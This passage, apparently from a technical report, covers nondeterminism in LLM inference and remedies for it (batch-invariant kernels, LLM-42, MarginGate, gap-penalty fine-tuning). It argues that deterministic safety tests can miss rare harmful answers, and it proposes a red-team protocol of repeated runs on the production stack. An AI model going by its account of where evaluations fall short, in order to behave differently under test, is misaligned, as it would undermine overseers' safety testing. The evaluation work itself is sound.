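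Long prompts show how this can happen. Suppose a server reads up to 8,192 tokens at a time, and two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive together. It reads all of the first and 2,192 tokens of the second. If attention processes each prompt in pieces of 2,048 tokens, the cut falls 144 tokens into the second prompt's second piece. The cut would move if the first prompt had a different length. LMSYS changed SGLang so that it cuts only between pieces. In its tests on Qwen3-8B, the ordinary mode gave up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, and the deterministic mode always gave one. Those tests compared text, which can match even when the scores differ slightly, so they don't contradict *Vosti*.

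### Other ways to get repeatable text

Running inference in 32-bit arithmetic makes changed tokens rare, though Yuan and colleagues found that it doesn't eliminate them. Their variant, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 for the calculation, which saves memory but not time. Chu and colleagues found that LayerCast increased the running time of five dense models by 133% to 374%.

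In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compute 32-bit sums in a fixed order. Their linear layers produced bitwise-identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPUs, which ordinary batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee. Their method was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the best earlier one.

Zhao and colleagues keep the batch size constant and leave most kernels unchanged, because most ordinary kernels give a token the same result anywhere in a batch of fixed size. Their system processes each prompt separately. During generation, it fills every batch up to 256 places with dummy tokens. The method raised throughput by 15% to 324% over vLLM's batch-invariant mode, with the smallest gains when few requests were active and most places held dummies. They tested determinism on only 32 prompts per model and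 up to 8 tokens per answer, but they required the token probabilities to match exactly, which is stricter than matching text.

LLM-42 lets the server generate tokens in the usual fast way and checks them afterwards:

1. The server generates a short run of tokens, such as 32, in ordinary batches.
2. It feeds them back through the model in one pass of fixed size, where the order of addition never varies.
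3. If the pass yields the same tokens, the server releases them to the user.
4. If the 20th token differs, the server keeps the first 19, takes the 20th from the checking pass, discards the rest and continues from there.

The server also replaces its stored intermediate results with those from the checking pass, so rounding differences can't affect later tokens. More than half of the requests needed no corrections. Only requests that ask for determinism are checked, so the test with one such request among eleven ran at 911 tokens per second instead of 415. Gond and colleagues measured speed only on Llama 3.1 8B, but they confirmed that the method gives correct results on the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B.

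Chu and colleagues' MarginGate runs this kind of check only when the logit gap is below a threshold. For Llama 3.1 8B, a threshold of 4 meant checking 18.6% of tokens, and all the tested answers matched the reference. This added 29% to the running time, compared with 65% for checking every token. For a dense DeepSeek reasoning model, the threshold had to be 16, which meant checking half of all tokens. This added 85% to the running time, more than the 72% for checking every token.

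These thresholds are the lowest ones that worked on a set of mathematics problems, so they aren't guaranteed to work on other prompts. Chu and colleagues also didn't test a mixture-of-experts model, where switching to a different expert occasionally shifts the scores far more than rounding does. A safe threshold for such a model might have to be even higher.

### Training the model to be more decisive

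Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to change the model instead of the server. They fine-tuned it with an added penalty for small gaps:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \max(0,\; m - g)$$

Here *L*<sub>CE</sub> is the usual training loss, *g* is the logit gap, *m* is the target gap and λ is the weight of the penalty. They set *m* to twice the 99.9th percentile of the shifts that batching caused, in case the top logit fell by the 99.9th-percentile shift while the runner-up rose by the same amount.

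On a dense model with 0.5 billion parameters, the share of answers that changed with the batch fell to 38.1%, from 53.8% with ordinary fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems. Accuracy also fell, from 35.94% to 33.06%. The median gap at which the remaining changes occurred was still 0.125, so the model had fewer close calls but was no more stable when they occurred. A model trained on mathematics was no more stable on programming.

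A more basic safety drawback is that the penalty rewards a larger lead for whichever token is already ahead, so on a borderline request it could just as easily make the model firmer in complying as in refusing. The method also produces a new model, which needs its own safety tests.

### None of these methods empties a full expert

All of these remedies deal with rounding, but token dropping and batch-aware routing would change answers even with exact arithmetic.

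| Remedy | Differences from rounding | Capacity overflow and batch-aware routing |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Removed, on a fixed serving stack | Remain, because other requests still compete for places or influence the choice of experts |
| 32-bit arithmetic | Rarer | Remain, for the same reason |
| Constant batch size (*CoRun*) | Removed, on a fixed serving stack | Remain, because the batch has the same size but different contents |
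| Checking every token (LLM-42) | Removed, on a fixed serving stack | Remain, because the checking pass also handles several requests together |
| Checking small gaps (MarginGate) | Removed in tests on dense models | Remain, and a change at a large gap would go unchecked |
| Fine-tuning for larger gaps | Fewer changed tokens | Remain, though larger gaps might hide some of the effects |

Gond et al. and Zhao et al. explicitly assume that other requests may affect how the server schedules a calculation but take no part in the calculation itself. This holds for dropless routing based only on each token's own scores. An operator whose server works differently has to change the routing rule to satisfy this assumption. A tester who can't change the rule can repeat the whole batch, with the same requests in the same order, but that reproduces only one of the many batches that users' requests might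 join.

### One repeatable draw

Suppose that 50 of 500 harmful prompts get a harmful answer in 30% of production batches, and the other 450 never do. A deterministic run gives each prompt one fixed verdict. About 15 of the 50 will probably count as failures, so the score will be near 3%, which is also the average failure rate in production. But the other 35 will look safe no matter how many times the tester repeats the run. Twenty runs under varied production conditions would almost certainly expose all 50.

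The main objection to relying on a deterministic test is that it repeats a single draw from the possible results. If the deployed server isn't deterministic, the tester has measured a different system. When rounding is the only difference, the average score will probably still be about right, but token dropping or batch-aware routing in production could shift it.

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing that identical output is the wrong default goal. A language model defines a probability for every possible answer, and a single answer per prompt hides the other answers. They report that deterministic runs systematically underestimate rare dangerous answers, which show up only with many samples and reworded prompts. Determinism also helps attackers, because an exploit that works once will keep working. They prefer "distributional reproducibility",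 meaning each kind of answer keeps the same frequency across seeds, hardware and batches, and "semantic stability", meaning the substance stays the same when the wording changes.

The case against testing each prompt once at temperature zero is strong, but it is a weaker argument against deterministic kernels. SGLang's deterministic mode also works at higher temperatures, where different random seeds can give different answers, and the tester can reproduce each one exactly. A tester can draw 1,000 answers with 1,000 seeds, estimate how often the model fails, and then replay any failure. Changing the seed doesn't show how answers vary with serving conditions, because this mode is designed to remove that variation.

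Joshi and colleagues accept that bitwise determinism is valuable for debugging, regression tests and some audits. It helps most in working out what caused a change. If 4% of verdicts flip between identical runs, a test with 500 prompts has about 20 flips even when the model hasn't changed, so it is hard to detect the effect of a patch that changes ten more verdicts. On a deterministic server with a consistent judge, the patch must have caused every change. Some of those changes will still be trivial, because almost any new weights will flip the verdicts on a few borderline prompts. An auditor can also confirm a disputed transcript by running it again, if the original run was also deterministic.

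If a provider served everyone deterministically, most of the objection would disappear, because a model that refused a prompt in the test would refuse every user who sent the same prompt with the same settings. Rewording the prompt could still change the answer. Offering determinism only on request, as LLM-42 allows, would solve only part of the problem, because test requests would go through a check that ordinary requests would not.

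### A test protocol

A sensible evaluation uses both kinds of run. For a test with 500 prompts it might go as follows:

1. **Fix the rules.** Before the first run, the testers choose the judge, the score, the acceptable error and the load levels.
2. **Make a deterministic reference run.** They use the deployed weights, number format and temperature, with saved seeds if the temperature is above zero. They then repeat the run at several batch sizes, with the prompts in a new order and the cache on and off, and compare token probabilities as well as text. A mismatch means that the mode doesn't fully cover this model or machine.
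3. **Repeat the test on the production stack.** Five runs each at quiet, normal and busy times give 7,500 responses. The other requests should resemble real traffic. A prompt that fails in 10% of runs has a 79% chance of failing at least once in 15.
4. **Compare the verdicts prompt by prompt.** If a verdict differs from the reference in every production run, the testers should look for a difference in configuration. If it changes with load, they should suspect a capacity limit, batch-aware routing or a fault at certain batch sizes. Scatter at every load level is what sampling, rounding and an inconsistent judge would produce.
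5. **Run the dangerous prompts again.** Any prompt that produced seriously harmful content even once needs perhaps 100 more runs at the load level where it failed most, and its own failure rate in the results.

Outside testers of a closed model can't do the second step or control the load. They can spread their runs over different hours and days, and ask the provider to do the reference run and disclose any limit on expert capacity.

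The record of settings should include everything a red team would save with a single finding, as well as the deterministic setting, the attention kernel, the number of GPUs, how the server splits long prompts, the seeds, the routing rule with any capacity factor, and the load during each run.
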